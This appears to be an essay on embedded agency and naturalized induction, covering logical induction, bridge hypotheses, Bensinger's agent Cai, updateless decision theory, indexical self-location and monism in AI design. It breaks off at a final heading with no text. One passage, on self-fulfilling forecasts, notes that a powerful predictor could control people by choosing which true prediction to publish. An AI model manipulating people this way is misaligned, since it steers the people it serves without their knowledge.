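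An agent inside the world it models must use a map that leaves most of that world out. An advantage of such a coarse map is that it can predict events before they happen. A tide table, for example, gives the time of high water a year in advance without tracking the movement of every drop. But an agent will usually need several coarse maps, and they may contradict one another where they overlap. The contradiction may be harmless, because both maps are only approximations, or it may mean that one of them needs correcting. *Embedded Agency* treats how to tell these cases apart, and when to move from one map to another, as an open problem on which standard probability theory offers little guidance.

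### Not knowing what one's own beliefs imply

A small agent might conceivably hold the right map anyway. It could know the true laws of physics and the world's exact initial state, if these are simple enough, and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can always force a win, but someone who knows the rules perfectly still doesn't know the answer. Uncertainty about what follows from one's existing beliefs is called logical uncertainty. More observation won't necessarily remove it, though more thinking may.

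*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about logical facts. Its example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In probability theory, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the claim about the digit is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 without doing any calculation.

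Logical uncertainty also makes it harder to learn from observation. The driver approaching the bridge could update on the empty lane because she knew how likely it was under each hypothesis. If her theory of traffic were so complicated that she couldn't work out what it predicted for that lane, she wouldn't know whether seeing it empty counted for or against the theory.

An agent could give mathematical statements starting probabilities and update them whenever one is proved, but according to *Embedded Agency*, this remedy fails in much the same way as the agent with the coin. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. None of the available hypotheses is then correct, and the agent's beliefs can swing wildly as proofs come in.

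Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, which treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell. The prices must not allow unlimited profits to any trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited sum. Suppose the agent kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for one far-off digit after another. A trader who bought every share would collect $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents a share, and could go on forever. The price must therefore approach 10 cents if no fast method predicts the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition and prove that it learns many mathematical patterns well before it can prove the individual cases. It also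 develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without paradox. They call the algorithm impractical. It wastes computing resources, does not decide what to think about, and has guarantees only for the long run, with poor limits on how long that might be.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Making a map can change the territory before anyone reads it, as when an observer has to touch a thing to measure it. Svozil points out that in classical physics the disturbance can in principle be as small as one likes. For example, a very light pendulum coupled to a very heavy one hardly affects it. In quantum mechanics the disturbance has a minimum, because the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum.

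Forecasts that people believe can have much larger effects. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1 each, but only $30 in cash. Ten of them need their money today whatever happens. The other 90 will try to withdraw theirs only if they expect the cash to run out. A newspaper that everyone trusts forecasts how many depositors will come to withdraw their money. Any forecast up to 30 brings ten people to the bank, and any higher forecast brings all 100. Forecasts of 10 and 100 are therefore both correct, though the bank's accounts are the same in both cases. A forecast of 50 is wrong because 100 people come.

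Unlike the shepherd's extra pebbles, which brought no extra sheep, the newspaper's forecast of extra withdrawals can cause them. The rule has two fixed points, 10 and 100 withdrawals. Either forecast would come true if published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An editor who keeps replacing the draft forecast with the number of withdrawals it would cause will settle on 10 if the first draft is 30, and on 100 if it is 31. *Embedded Agency* observes that a powerful predictor can control people by choosing among the predictions that would come true. People can limit this control by choosing how they respond to predictions. If the 90 depositors resolved to ignore the newspaper, only the forecast of 10 would be correct.

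An agent's beliefs about itself can also come true this way, without anyone else involved. In a problem that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It first searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose S is the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false.

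Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it, takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first part of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second part is also true. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. So S is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5. It never takes the $10, so it never sees anything that would correct its mistake.

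One remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally. The survey suggests that an agent that is too sure of what it will do should do something else, as the contrary walker does. The agent would soon learn from repeated trials what the $10 is worth. In other cases, however, such trials can mislead it. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard might face an interviewer who can read the applicant's code. A single theft, committed as a rare random experiment, might be profitable because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. But if the applicant concluded from this that stealing is profitable and stole regularly, the interviewer would foresee the thefts and reject the applicant.

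## Linking what an agent perceives to the physical world

An agent tests even a coarse map by comparing the map's predictions with what the agent perceives, but the two come in different formats. A camera outputs a grid of numbers, while a theory of the room describes tables or atoms. To check whether the theory predicted the picture, the agent needs a belief about which arrangements of atoms produce which numbers. Bensinger calls such a belief a bridge hypothesis. The agent assigns it a probability, like any other hypothesis, and can revise it. Programmers could instead build in a bridge axiom, a fixed link that the agent cannot doubt.

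Bridge hypotheses are part of the open problem of designing a reasoner that treats its own data and computations as processes in the world it models. Bensinger calls this problem naturalized induction.

### Cai and its four patches of colour

Bensinger's imaginary agent Cai receives a stream of colours, each of them cyan, yellow or magenta, and tries to predict the next ones. So far it has received

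CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai starts out believing that it lives in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, grey or black, and its neighbours' shades determine its next shade. ("Believing" here means that Cai makes predictions and chooses actions as if this were so.) Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. Tiles in this world don't affect each other diagonally, so all of Cai's data must come from the four tiles that share a side with it. It therefore reads the colours in groups of four, one each from the south, west, north and east, in that order. It never perceives the corner tiles and has to infer their shades.

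Bensinger gives Cai two hypotheses. In Hypothesis A, one rule covers all four sides: a black tile looks cyan, a white tile looks yellow and a grey tile looks magenta. Cai can then translate its colours into tiles:

| Moment | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | white | white | grey |
| 2 | black | white | white | white |
| 3 | black | white | black | grey |
| 4 | black | white | white | white |

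The laws of Cai's world have to account for this pattern. Under Hypothesis A, they work the same way in every direction, so they can't include a rule that southern tiles stay black. The difference between south and north has to come from the hidden corners or the tiles' initial shades, and the laws are fairly complicated. Hypothesis B has a more complicated link between tiles and colours, but it removes most of the complexity from the laws.

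A belief about colours can simplify physics. Suppose a tile's apparent colour depends on which side it is on, so that a white tile looks cyan to the south and yellow anywhere else. All four visible tiles are then white at moments 2 and 4, and the southern and western tiles are white throughout, so the physical laws have much less to explain.

Hypotheses A and B both fit the sixteen colours, but they contain different laws, so they predict different tiles later on and different colours for Cai. Until those colours arrive, Cai can only weigh the two hypotheses against each other.

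### What a bridge costs

Solomonoff's prior offers a way to do the weighing, since it halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of description. The figures that follow are an illustration and not Bensinger's own. One rule for all four sides has to pair three shades with three colours. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do this, and picking one of them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. With a separate rule for each side there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 ways, which takes 10.3 bits. (Cai also needs to know which colour comes from which side, but that costs the same either way.)

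Separate rules therefore add about 7.8 bits, which divides the hypothesis's weight by 216. Each bit they remove from the laws doubles that weight. If they shorten the laws by seven bits, the hypothesis with separate rules is still less likely, at odds of 128 to 216. Eight bits put it slightly ahead, and ten put it ahead by almost 5 to 1. If both hypotheses make definite predictions, a single unexpected colour can outweigh all of this.

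The calculation gives bridges and laws the same penalty per bit. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a follow-up to the essay that introduced Cai, warns that a designer may set one penalty too high or too low relative to the other. If the penalty for bridges were halved, for example, separate rules would only have to shorten the physical laws by about 3.9 bits, and Cai would too readily attribute regularities in the world to quirks of its own senses.

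Bensinger describes where this leads if bridges carry no complexity penalty. Cai could then believe that the universe consists of one apricot, each of whose atoms has its own bridge to some elaborate experience. The physics of the apricot is very simple because the bridges in effect list every colour that Cai has seen. Each colour in the list takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so the first sixteen take about 25 bits and the first hundred take 158. Laws and a colour rule take the same number of bits however long the stream becomes. If Hypothesis A took 40 bits altogether, it would become shorter than the list at the twenty-sixth colour. Cai hasn't yet seen enough colours to prefer Hypothesis A on length alone, but the list also predicts nothing.

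A designer could also make the opposite mistake and accept only the simplest possible bridge, that a thing exists if and only if the agent experiences it. This would build the mind projection fallacy into the agent. Cai would conclude that the world is made of cyan, yellow and magenta patches and has no corner tiles, because it never sees any. A robot with this bridge would have to conclude that the room had vanished whenever somebody covered its lens, and it would need a special law to explain why the furniture always came back in the same places.

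### Bridges to the agent's own hardware

Some of an agent's data come from inside it. An agent that senses how much memory it is using can infer that the world contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. Other bridge hypotheses link a decision the agent records to the movement of an arm. They can also connect two senses. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* gives the example "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate", the chemical that gives bananas their smell.

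Cai's picture of itself must be wrong somewhere. One tile with three shades can't carry out the calculations Cai performs, so either they happen outside the grid or the grid is more complicated than Cai supposes. To predict its own behaviour, Cai would have to find out which physical process does its computing and how that process relates to the colours.

People had to solve the same problem. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood. Anatomists later dissected the brains of people who looked like them, saw a fine mesh of cells under the microscope, and concluded that a similar mesh did their own thinking. Bensinger thinks a machine might find this step easier. If it examined its transistors and found each at either a positive or a negative voltage, it might only need to work out which voltage stood for a 1, which is one bit of information for the whole machine if every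 transistor follows the same convention.

Programmers could write the machine's bridge, its account of how its data arise from physics, in as an axiom, but they aren't certain of that account themselves, and the hardware may change after they have gone. Suppose a technician swaps the red and blue wires of a robot's camera, and the next morning the tomatoes look blue. If the robot can't revise its bridge, it has to conclude that the tomatoes have changed colour. Otherwise, it can compare two explanations. It might give swapped wires a probability of one in a thousand, and an overnight exchange of colours among all red and blue things a probability of one in a million. Both explanations predict the same pictures, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wires.

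In the comments on the follow-up essay, its writer adds that a complete bridge hypothesis should say which physical states give the agent no data, such as death or unconsciousness. The agent can't learn this part of the hypothesis from its own death, but it can revise it when it learns something new about how its hardware fails.

### Whether an agent could do without them

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* concedes that bridge hypotheses are awkward and sound like a return to Descartes. If a physical agent comes to understand itself completely, one might expect its beliefs about its sensations to merge with its beliefs about the world. The essay replies that learning requires both percepts, which produce updates, and hypotheses, which the updates change. Without hypotheses, the agent Cai would see colours but never expect anything. Without percepts, its picture of the world would never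 change. With both but no link between them, it would see colours but learn nothing about the world from them. The link joins two descriptions, which can both describe the same physical thing.

This is a good argument that a conversion has to happen somewhere, but it doesn't show that the agent must keep the conversion as a separate belief. AIXI is a counterexample, because its programs can contain whatever conversion from world to percept they need anywhere in their code. A program that includes a swap of red and blue can explain the blue tomatoes as well as any bridge hypothesis could. But nothing in the program need mark which parts describe the room and which describe the camera. A designer who wanted to give the agent a new camera and keep what it had learned about the room would have no obvious part of the code to replace.

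A commenter on the essay described the opposite of AIXI, an agent that represents only the world and records each percept as a change in its model. When light strikes the camera, this agent might write "sensor 40 is bright" directly into its description of the room. Its designers have already decided which object in the model the data are about, and that decision is a bridge axiom, even though the agent appears to have no bridges. If a loose cable garbles the signal, the agent adds a falsehood to its model and has no way to doubt it.

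Another commenter had developed a formal theory of intelligence that makes no explicit division between universe and bridge. It still gives the agent bridging rules from the start, as part of a built-in model of reality. The theory relates every other hypothesis to that model, so the agent doesn't have to restate the rules for each one.

Alex Flint raised a different worry with Bensinger. Believing in bridges between an agent's perceptions and the physical world seems to require a "bright red line" between the agent's internal processing and everything outside it. Flint imagined an AI made of gears and pulleys that is already sensing and acting. An observer may find it useful to say that certain gears carry out its reasoning, but that division seems to be part of the observer's map rather than a feature of the gears themselves.

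The follow-up essay answers in a footnote that its main concern is how an agent can relate its own data to physics, a problem that is harder to avoid than how an outsider could relate the agent's data to physics. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A robot can learn from a picture without finding an exact boundary between itself and the world. It could count the light at the lens as its percept, or the charge on the camera chip, or the number that reaches memory. The later the point it chooses, the more of the camera the bridge has to describe, and the more faults it can allow for. A robot whose percept is the number in memory can suspect the cable, while one whose percept is the light at the lens has assumed that everything behind the lens works.

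Flint's worry also applies when an agent has a physical description of a world and must work out whether it is part of that world. *Puzzles for Physicalists* illustrates this with the Game of Life. A complete record of which cells are on at each moment does not specify which patterns in the grid are agents or what their thoughts refer to. Finding the agents requires concepts that the record doesn't contain.

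### Which physical process is the agent?

An agent's decisions can depend on how it links what it perceives to the physical world. *Naturalized induction*, a forum post on decision theory, starts with an easy case. An agent considers five possible worlds and gives each a probability of 1/5. Two of them contain no agents, and another contains no agent making the observation this agent has just made. The agent rules out those three and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each.

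The post then describes a harder case, in which only one of two possible worlds is real. Each world contains an agent in a room with a button, and the two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of value in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. The deciding agent knows that the occupant of the first world is an instance of itself. If it also counts the occupant of the second world as an instance of itself, then either world could be the real one. At equal odds, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5, so it should not press the button. If it doesn't count the second occupant, it can infer from its own existence that the second world isn't real, so pressing is worth 1.

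So the agent must decide how similar is similar enough. The writer of *Naturalized induction* doubts that there is a right answer, suspecting that no claim that a physical process runs a certain program can be objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test one. That goes too far for ordinary computers. Engineers test whether a chip runs a program by feeding it inputs and reading the results, and they take a high voltage to mean 1. What they can't test is whether that reading is the only correct one. Under a strange enough reading, the jostling atoms of a rock also add up numbers. But someone would have to write that reading out sum by sum, so it fails for the same reason as the apricot: its length grows with everything it explains, while the engineers' reading fits on a line. Pricing the readings in this way excludes rocks. It doesn't settle what to do about a near copy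 of the agent with a few parts missing. (Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to define mathematically which programs a physical world is running.)

A behaviourist would ignore an agent's parts and identify it by what it does. Treutlein (2017) made a proposal of this kind on the AI Alignment Forum, in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. *Naturalized induction* considers a version in which a physical process runs a program to the extent that the results of the process correlate with the program's output. It favours this direction but raises two objections. The technical one is that two quantities can depend on each other in many ways, so no single number captures how closely a process matches a program, though requiring a perfect match could avoid this problem.

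The more serious objection is that programs with the same output can work very differently inside. Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and slots each into its sorted position. Merge sort divides the list into halves, sorts each half and combines them. Both return the same result for every list, but the writer thinks it is wrong to say that they have the same experiences.

How much this matters depends on what the agent perceives. If its only data are the lists it receives, it can't tell whether it is using merge sort or insertion sort, and a bridge that treats the two alike discards no information the agent could have learned from. If the agent also senses its own memory, its data would differ between the two methods, because merge sort usually needs extra space to combine the halves and insertion sort needs hardly any. A bridge based on sorted lists alone would then get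 those data wrong. Behaviour also identifies an agent poorly when there is little of it. A coin toss has a 1 in 2 chance of matching a single decision whether to press, while ten tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten such decisions.

### Choosing a policy in advance

The follow-up essay identifies only one candidate for doing without bridges altogether, updateless decision theory, which Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai had suggested. An agent that follows this theory never revises its probabilities when data come in. It uses only its prior to choose a whole policy, which is a plan for how to respond to each percept it might receive, and then carries out the plan.

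The driver on her way to the bridge can decide before leaving home what to do in each case. Suppose reaching a closed bridge would delay her by 60 minutes and a detour by 20. The probability that the lane is empty and the bridge is closed is 0.18, so driving on when the lane is empty adds 0.18 × 60 = 10.8 minutes to her expected delay. The lane is empty with probability 0.42, so taking the detour whenever it is empty adds 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 minutes, and she plans to take it. If a car comes towards her, driving on adds 1.2 minutes and the detour 11.6, so in that case she plans to drive on. She never calculates the 0.43 probability that the bridge is closed given an empty lane, which updating gave her, though updating would have led her to the same choices.

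Her plan still depends on a link between percepts and the world. She got 0.18 and 0.42 from her assumptions about how likely an empty lane is when the bridge is closed and when it is open. The updateless agent doesn't update, but the figures it starts with now contain that link. The agent also has to know where in the world its policy will have effects, which means finding the physical processes that carry it out, the same question the button raised. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* leaves the matter open, and its writer admits to not understanding the theory well enough to judge.

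*Naturalized induction* tries to avoid making the agent search for which thing in a world it is. It adds a fictitious copy of the agent, outside physics, to every possible world and has the agent pretend to be certain that it is this copy. The agent then exists in every world by assumption, and it influences a world only to the extent that things in that world tend to do what it does. A commenter replied that the original updateless theory already included this kind of approach.

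However, in the case of the two worlds, this agent never presses the button, because it always treats the second world as possibly real. This holds even when the second world very obviously contains no instance of the agent, so the agent gives up a unit of value to guard against a loss that its own existence rules out. The writer remained undecided about the idea and remarked that it amounts to mapping one's program onto fictions instead of one's real instances.

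### "You are here"

Cai also believes that it is the middle tile. This is a belief about self-location, not a law or a colour rule. In a grid of nine tiles, it follows from Cai's other beliefs, since only the middle tile has neighbours on all four sides. In a grid of twenty-five, nine tiles have neighbours on all four sides, so Cai could know all the laws and the shade of every tile and still not know which tile it was.

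In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every circuit of the counter, and he finally realised that he was the shopper. He had believed correctly all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his trolley only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in his belief essential because nothing can replace it in the explanation of what he did. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

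The same thing happens with places and times. Perry describes a professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon and gets up only when he realises that it is noon now. Perry also imagines two lost campers who could mark the same sentences in a guidebook as true and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that an agent could have a complete description of the world and still not know which individual in it he is. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before without learning any new fact about what the world is like, because he already knew them all.

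Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. The god who learns who he is ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. This gives a designer a convenient format for an agent's hypotheses, each of which describes a world and a position in it.

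An agent usually finds its position through its percepts. Lewis discusses Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia whom Perry had imagined lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, but reading alone can't tell him who or where he is. He also sees certain shelves in front of him. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world is seeing just that, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on the sixth floor, he knows who and where he is. Lewis suggests that the gods may lack such help because they might see every part of their world equally well, and so have no way to tell from which place they are looking.

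Some philosophers think there is nothing here to explain. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever set out in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) to show that the whole topic "is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's answer to them devastating, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that essential indexicals do exist, at least in the sense he originally meant. A robot's designer doesn't have to settle the whole dispute. When a robot with a correct floor plan finds out which room it is in, its behavior changes even though the plan hasn't. Something else inside the robot must have changed, whether or not it is a special kind of belief.

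### Paying for a position

Suppose that 1,024 identical robots wake up, each in a different one of a hotel's 1,024 identical rooms and each with a complete and correct plan of the building. In one minute, a lamp will turn red in one particular room. Every robot can locate that room on the plan but doesn't know which room it is in. If a robot considers each room equally likely to be its own, it assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to seeing the red lamp. The robot that sees the lamp turn red gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, which is enough to identify its room.

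An agent that weights its hypotheses by their length would count those 10 bits against any hypothesis that places it in one particular room. If such a hypothesis is true, its lower starting weight adds at most 10 bits to the agent's total prediction loss over its whole life, by the bound that holds for every Bayesian.

The penalty for specifying an agent's position becomes controversial when the agent doesn't know how many observers there are. Suppose that the hotel has either one room or 1,024, with a robot in each, and that the two sizes are equally likely given everything known about its construction. If the robot applies this penalty, it divides the large hotel's probability of 1/2 equally among the 1,024 rooms, giving each 1/2,048. These still add up to 1/2, so the robot learns nothing about the hotel's size from waking up. Then it opens the door and sees that it is in room 1. This was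 certain if the hotel is small but had a probability of only 1/1,024 if it is large, so the odds are now 1,024 to 1 that the hotel is small.

Philosophers who accept what Nick Bostrom named the self-indication assumption dispute the charge. They hold that one's own existence favours worlds with more observers in one's situation, in proportion to their number. In effect, they give each room in the large hotel the full weight of 1/2 instead of dividing that weight among the rooms. When the robot wakes up, its odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the large hotel, and they return to even once it sees that it is in room 1.

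Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Under the first, a number on a door is overwhelming evidence about the size of a building. Under the second, the robot is almost certain of that size before looking at anything. *Naturalized induction* raises but does not answer the question of whether extra observers make a world more probable. The *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* author told a reader that knowledge of one's own position didn't seem to be a solved problem.

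An updateless agent can decline to answer, because it chooses one policy for all its copies and never asks which of them it is. *Naturalized induction* counts this as an advantage of its own version. But the disagreement over how to count observers can reappear as a disagreement over what the agent wants. Suppose each robot can bet $1 at even odds, before it opens its door, that the hotel is large. If they all bet, the robots in the large hotel win $1,024 in total, and the single robot in the small hotel loses $1. A policy that maximizes total winnings accepts the bet, with an expected gain of $511.50, as though the large hotel were far more likely. A policy that maximizes average winnings per robot is indifferent, as though the two hotels were equally likely.

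## Combining the distinction with monism

An agent with bridge hypotheses describes its percepts separately from the physical world. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger proposes keeping these two descriptions, and with them the distinction between map and territory, while having the agent's hypotheses treat its own data and calculations as physical processes. Using two descriptions may seem to imply that thoughts and matter are two kinds of thing, as Descartes concluded about people, but Bensinger does not draw that conclusion.

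Monism is the view that everything is of one kind. Physicalists think this kind is physical, and idealists think it is mental. Dualists believe in two kinds, minds and matter. Besides asking which view is true, the designer of a reasoner has to ask which views the machine's hypotheses can express. A machine is dualist in this sense if every hypothesis it can form puts its own calculations outside physics, even if it has no explicit position on dualism. Bensinger says in a footnote that he wants a physicalist machine, because the world appears to consist of physics. Monism alone would allow a machine whose hypotheses describe everything as made of abstract objects, or of something he calls "morality fluid".

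### How gravity drowned

Bensinger's example of too little separation is TALE-SPIN, a program that James Meehan wrote at Yale in 1975 and 1976. *The Metanovel* (Meehan, 1976) describes how it made up stories from knowledge about physical needs, social rules and planning. In one story, Henry Ant walks to a river bank where his friend Bill Bird is sitting, slips and falls in, and the story ends with "Gravity drowned."

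The program had a rule for characters who move involuntarily because another character is carrying them. Meehan used the same rule for falling, so gravity became a character that carries others downwards. When Henry fell into the river, the program therefore put gravity in the river too. Henry had a friend nearby to rescue him, but the program had no record that gravity had friends or could swim, so gravity drowned. *Off the Beaten Plot*, by Montfort and Kusnick, also traces the ending to Meehan's treatment of gravity as a character.

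An agent should consider whether gravity pulls rocks down, but it would waste time considering whether gravity pulls electromagnetism down. Bensinger therefore wants the agent to sort things into types and ignore combinations that make no sense, though perhaps without assigning them a probability of exactly zero.

Separating the types too strictly causes the opposite failure. Suppose an agent examines its own reasoning and finds the string 000110. An agent like TALE-SPIN might try to calculate the string's angular momentum. A Cartesian agent can't consider that the string might be a pattern of voltages on a chip, so it can't hypothesize that a certain change to its hardware would make it smell what it now sees.

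TALE-SPIN doesn't fit this contrast perfectly. Wardrip-Fruin explains in *Reading Digital Literature* that such "mis-spun tales" were errors that Meehan put into English by hand, and weren't typical of the program's output. In a story the program wrote correctly, a thirsty character named George falls into a river and Wilma lifts him out with her claw. Although the program treated forces as characters in the mis-spun tales, it kept each character's map separate from the territory by storing facts about its world apart from what each character believed. When Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey, George decides to lie, and the program creates a description of a bee and its honey that no character believes yet, not even George.

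Tale-Spin did merge map and territory in the case of love. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.5*, quotes Meehan's remark that "John loves Mary" is shorthand for John's believing that he loves her. Meehan wasn't sure it meant anything to say that John loves Mary if John doesn't believe he does. A program built on this principle can't tell the story of a man who is the last to notice that he is in love, although many romantic films have that plot.

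A reader of Wardrip-Fruin's *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (2006) recalls a similar failure in a later version by another programmer. Police in the story wanted to know where a family had hidden some drugs, and they could beat people until they talked. The rule for beating someone didn't require the police to believe that the person knew the answer, so they beat up the entire family, none of whom knew.

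### The argument for two representations of one kind of thing

Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, asks how a physical thing can extract knowledge of the world from perception and use it to act successfully, and suggests that this could be one of the defining questions of AI. Bensinger's answer rests on an argument that he doesn't set out in steps but that comes to this:

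1. The agent's computations are physical processes in the world it models.
2. To act well, the agent must predict what would change those computations.
3. To predict this, it must describe them in the terms it uses for everything else.
4. To learn, it must give its data and its hypotheses separate functions.
5. So it needs two kinds of representation, although the things they represent are all of one kind.

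A robot's computations are physical, but they may not belong to the world it models. The program that controls a character in a video game runs on a processor that nothing in the game can damage. If a dragon burns the character, the program only receives a new input. A Cartesian map of the game is correct, so premise 1 is false for this program as long as the game is all it has to model. The premise is true of a robot that works in the same building as its processor.

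Many useful machines never predict what would change their computations. A chess program can play well without a model of power cuts. Programmers can protect a machine with rules, for example by forbidding a robot to go near the furnace because its processor makes errors above 80 °C. But that rule won't help if someone leaves the robot in a closed van on a hot day. A robot that knows its processor makes errors above 80 °C can work out that the van is dangerous too. Premise 2 therefore applies to agents that will meet dangers their designers didn't list.

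A robot could also learn about each danger separately. It might notice that its sums go wrong after an hour by the furnace without knowing why. This gets harder as the dangers multiply. With 20 kinds of outside event and 30 parts of its own machinery, the robot would have 600 pairings to learn about. If it describes the events and parts in the same terms, such as temperature and voltage, it needs only 50 descriptions and some general laws, which it can learn from kettles and lamps. It can then make predictions about pairings it has never observed, including those it wouldn't survive. "Must" is too strong in premise 3, but a robot without a common vocabulary would be at a severe disadvantage.

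The robot can't hold a complete description of itself, but a rough one is enough. Bensinger gives Cai, his imaginary agent in a world of tiles, a body with a sensor on its left side, a motor on its right, and neither on its top or bottom. If Cai learns that its choices depend on what the left side detects, it has a reason to protect that side. It can also foresee that something it hasn't sensed might damage it from above.

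Premise 4 holds even though data and hypotheses may be physically alike. Suppose a program forecasts 65 degrees and its thermometer then reads 71. Both numbers are patterns of voltages in the same memory, distinguished by how the program uses them. It might move its forecast halfway towards the reading, to 68. If it instead overwrote the reading with the forecast, it would never find an error, and its forecast would stay at 65 whatever the weather. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* compares this division of labour to walking on two legs, which can be better than using one even though there is only one Earth to walk on.

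Premise 4 doesn't show that an agent needs a second way of describing itself, because things that differ in function can still be described in the same vocabulary. The agent could, for example, record its data in physical terms from the start. It needs a second description because it can read 000110 in its own reasoning before it has found out which transistors hold the string. If it later finds that it picked the wrong transistors, it can correct that belief without changing its record of the string.

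The argument also covers only the agent's own computations. It gives no reason to think that numbers are physical, for example.

### Two readings of "the map is part of the territory"

A reader called Adele_L summed up the problem by saying that an AI needs to realise that the map is part of the territory. Bensinger agreed, provided this means that representations exist and that physical systems must therefore implement them. But he pointed out that a Cartesian also accepts the sentence and takes it to mean that the mental and the physical are separate "countries" in a larger territory.

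A physicalist thinks that a complete list of what an agent's atoms are doing already includes the agent's beliefs, while a Cartesian would add the beliefs to that list. For the physicalist, beliefs are like the committee of a chess club. If three of the club's six members form its committee, a list of the six people already includes the committee, so it shouldn't be added as a seventh thing.

A dualist agent can also believe that matter affects its thoughts. Descartes believed this, and an agent that saw heat cause errors in its calculations might simply add a law about how heat affects minds. Monist and dualist agents differ in how they predict the effects of a new cause. An agent that takes its calculations to be processes on a chip will expect strong radiation to cause errors in them as soon as it learns that radiation disturbs chips, whereas an agent that takes them to be something else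 needs a further law about how radiation affects minds.

### Whether to build physicalism in

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, objected in the comments that an AI should leave open the possibility that the world isn't physical. An AI built to assume that the world consists of waves and particles would be wrong if everything turned out to consist of strings. He also raised the possibility that our universe is a simulation, run from another universe whose rules are nothing like our physics. An AI that could consider only physical theories would never discover this.

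Bensinger replied that he wanted the AI's beliefs to approach the truth quickly, and that the truth probably looks reasonably similar to current physics. He granted that the danger was serious, since a designer at the start of the twentieth century might have built in atoms. Kokotajlo answered that suitable priors would be enough, without ruling anything out.

Another commenter, glomerulus, explained why a low prior is safer than a prior of zero. Suppose an AI starts out 99% sure that the sky is orange, and what it sees each time it looks is a thousand times more likely if the sky is blue than if it is orange. After one look, its probability for orange falls to about 9%, and after a second to about 0.01%. But if it had given blue a probability of zero, no amount of evidence could have raised it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

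But evidence can correct a bad prior only if the rival hypotheses predict different things. Bensinger worried about giving too much weight to a hypothesis such as "the irreducible witch down the street did it". If the witch can do anything, it is hard to say which percepts would count against the hypothesis. Solomonoff's prior can't assign it a weight either, because no program computes a witch of this kind.

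Bensinger wanted to limit the hypotheses because people have to check an AI's prior before they switch the AI on, and a prior that covers every strange idea may be too complicated to check. He doubted that anyone could define "general open-mindedness" precisely, since doing so would require specifying which strings of words count as a theory of what the world consists of. His exchange with Kokotajlo about morality fluid supports this doubt. Kokotajlo at first excluded morality fluid from his list of possibilities because he thought the phrase had no meaning. Bensinger then suggested it could mean that physics might reduce to the structure of human morality, with the mathematics of fairness explaining dark energy. Kokotajlo found this implausible but agreed that an AI should be able to consider it.

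A prior that favours monism without requiring it would meet part of Kokotajlo's objection. One commenter imagined an agent's models as a hierarchy in which detailed models supply the settings for coarser ones. For example, to predict how a friend will behave while helping someone move house, the agent needs both physics and psychology, because heavy boxes make people tired. Monism is the assumption that the hierarchy has a single root. The commenter asked whether designers should build this in or merely give a higher prior to hierarchies with fewer roots. If the prior penalised a second root by ten bits, a dualist theory would start with about a thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have, but it could overtake its rivals if its predictions were better. People would still have to check that prior, so Bensinger's practical worry would remain.

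### Whether a dualist machine could learn better

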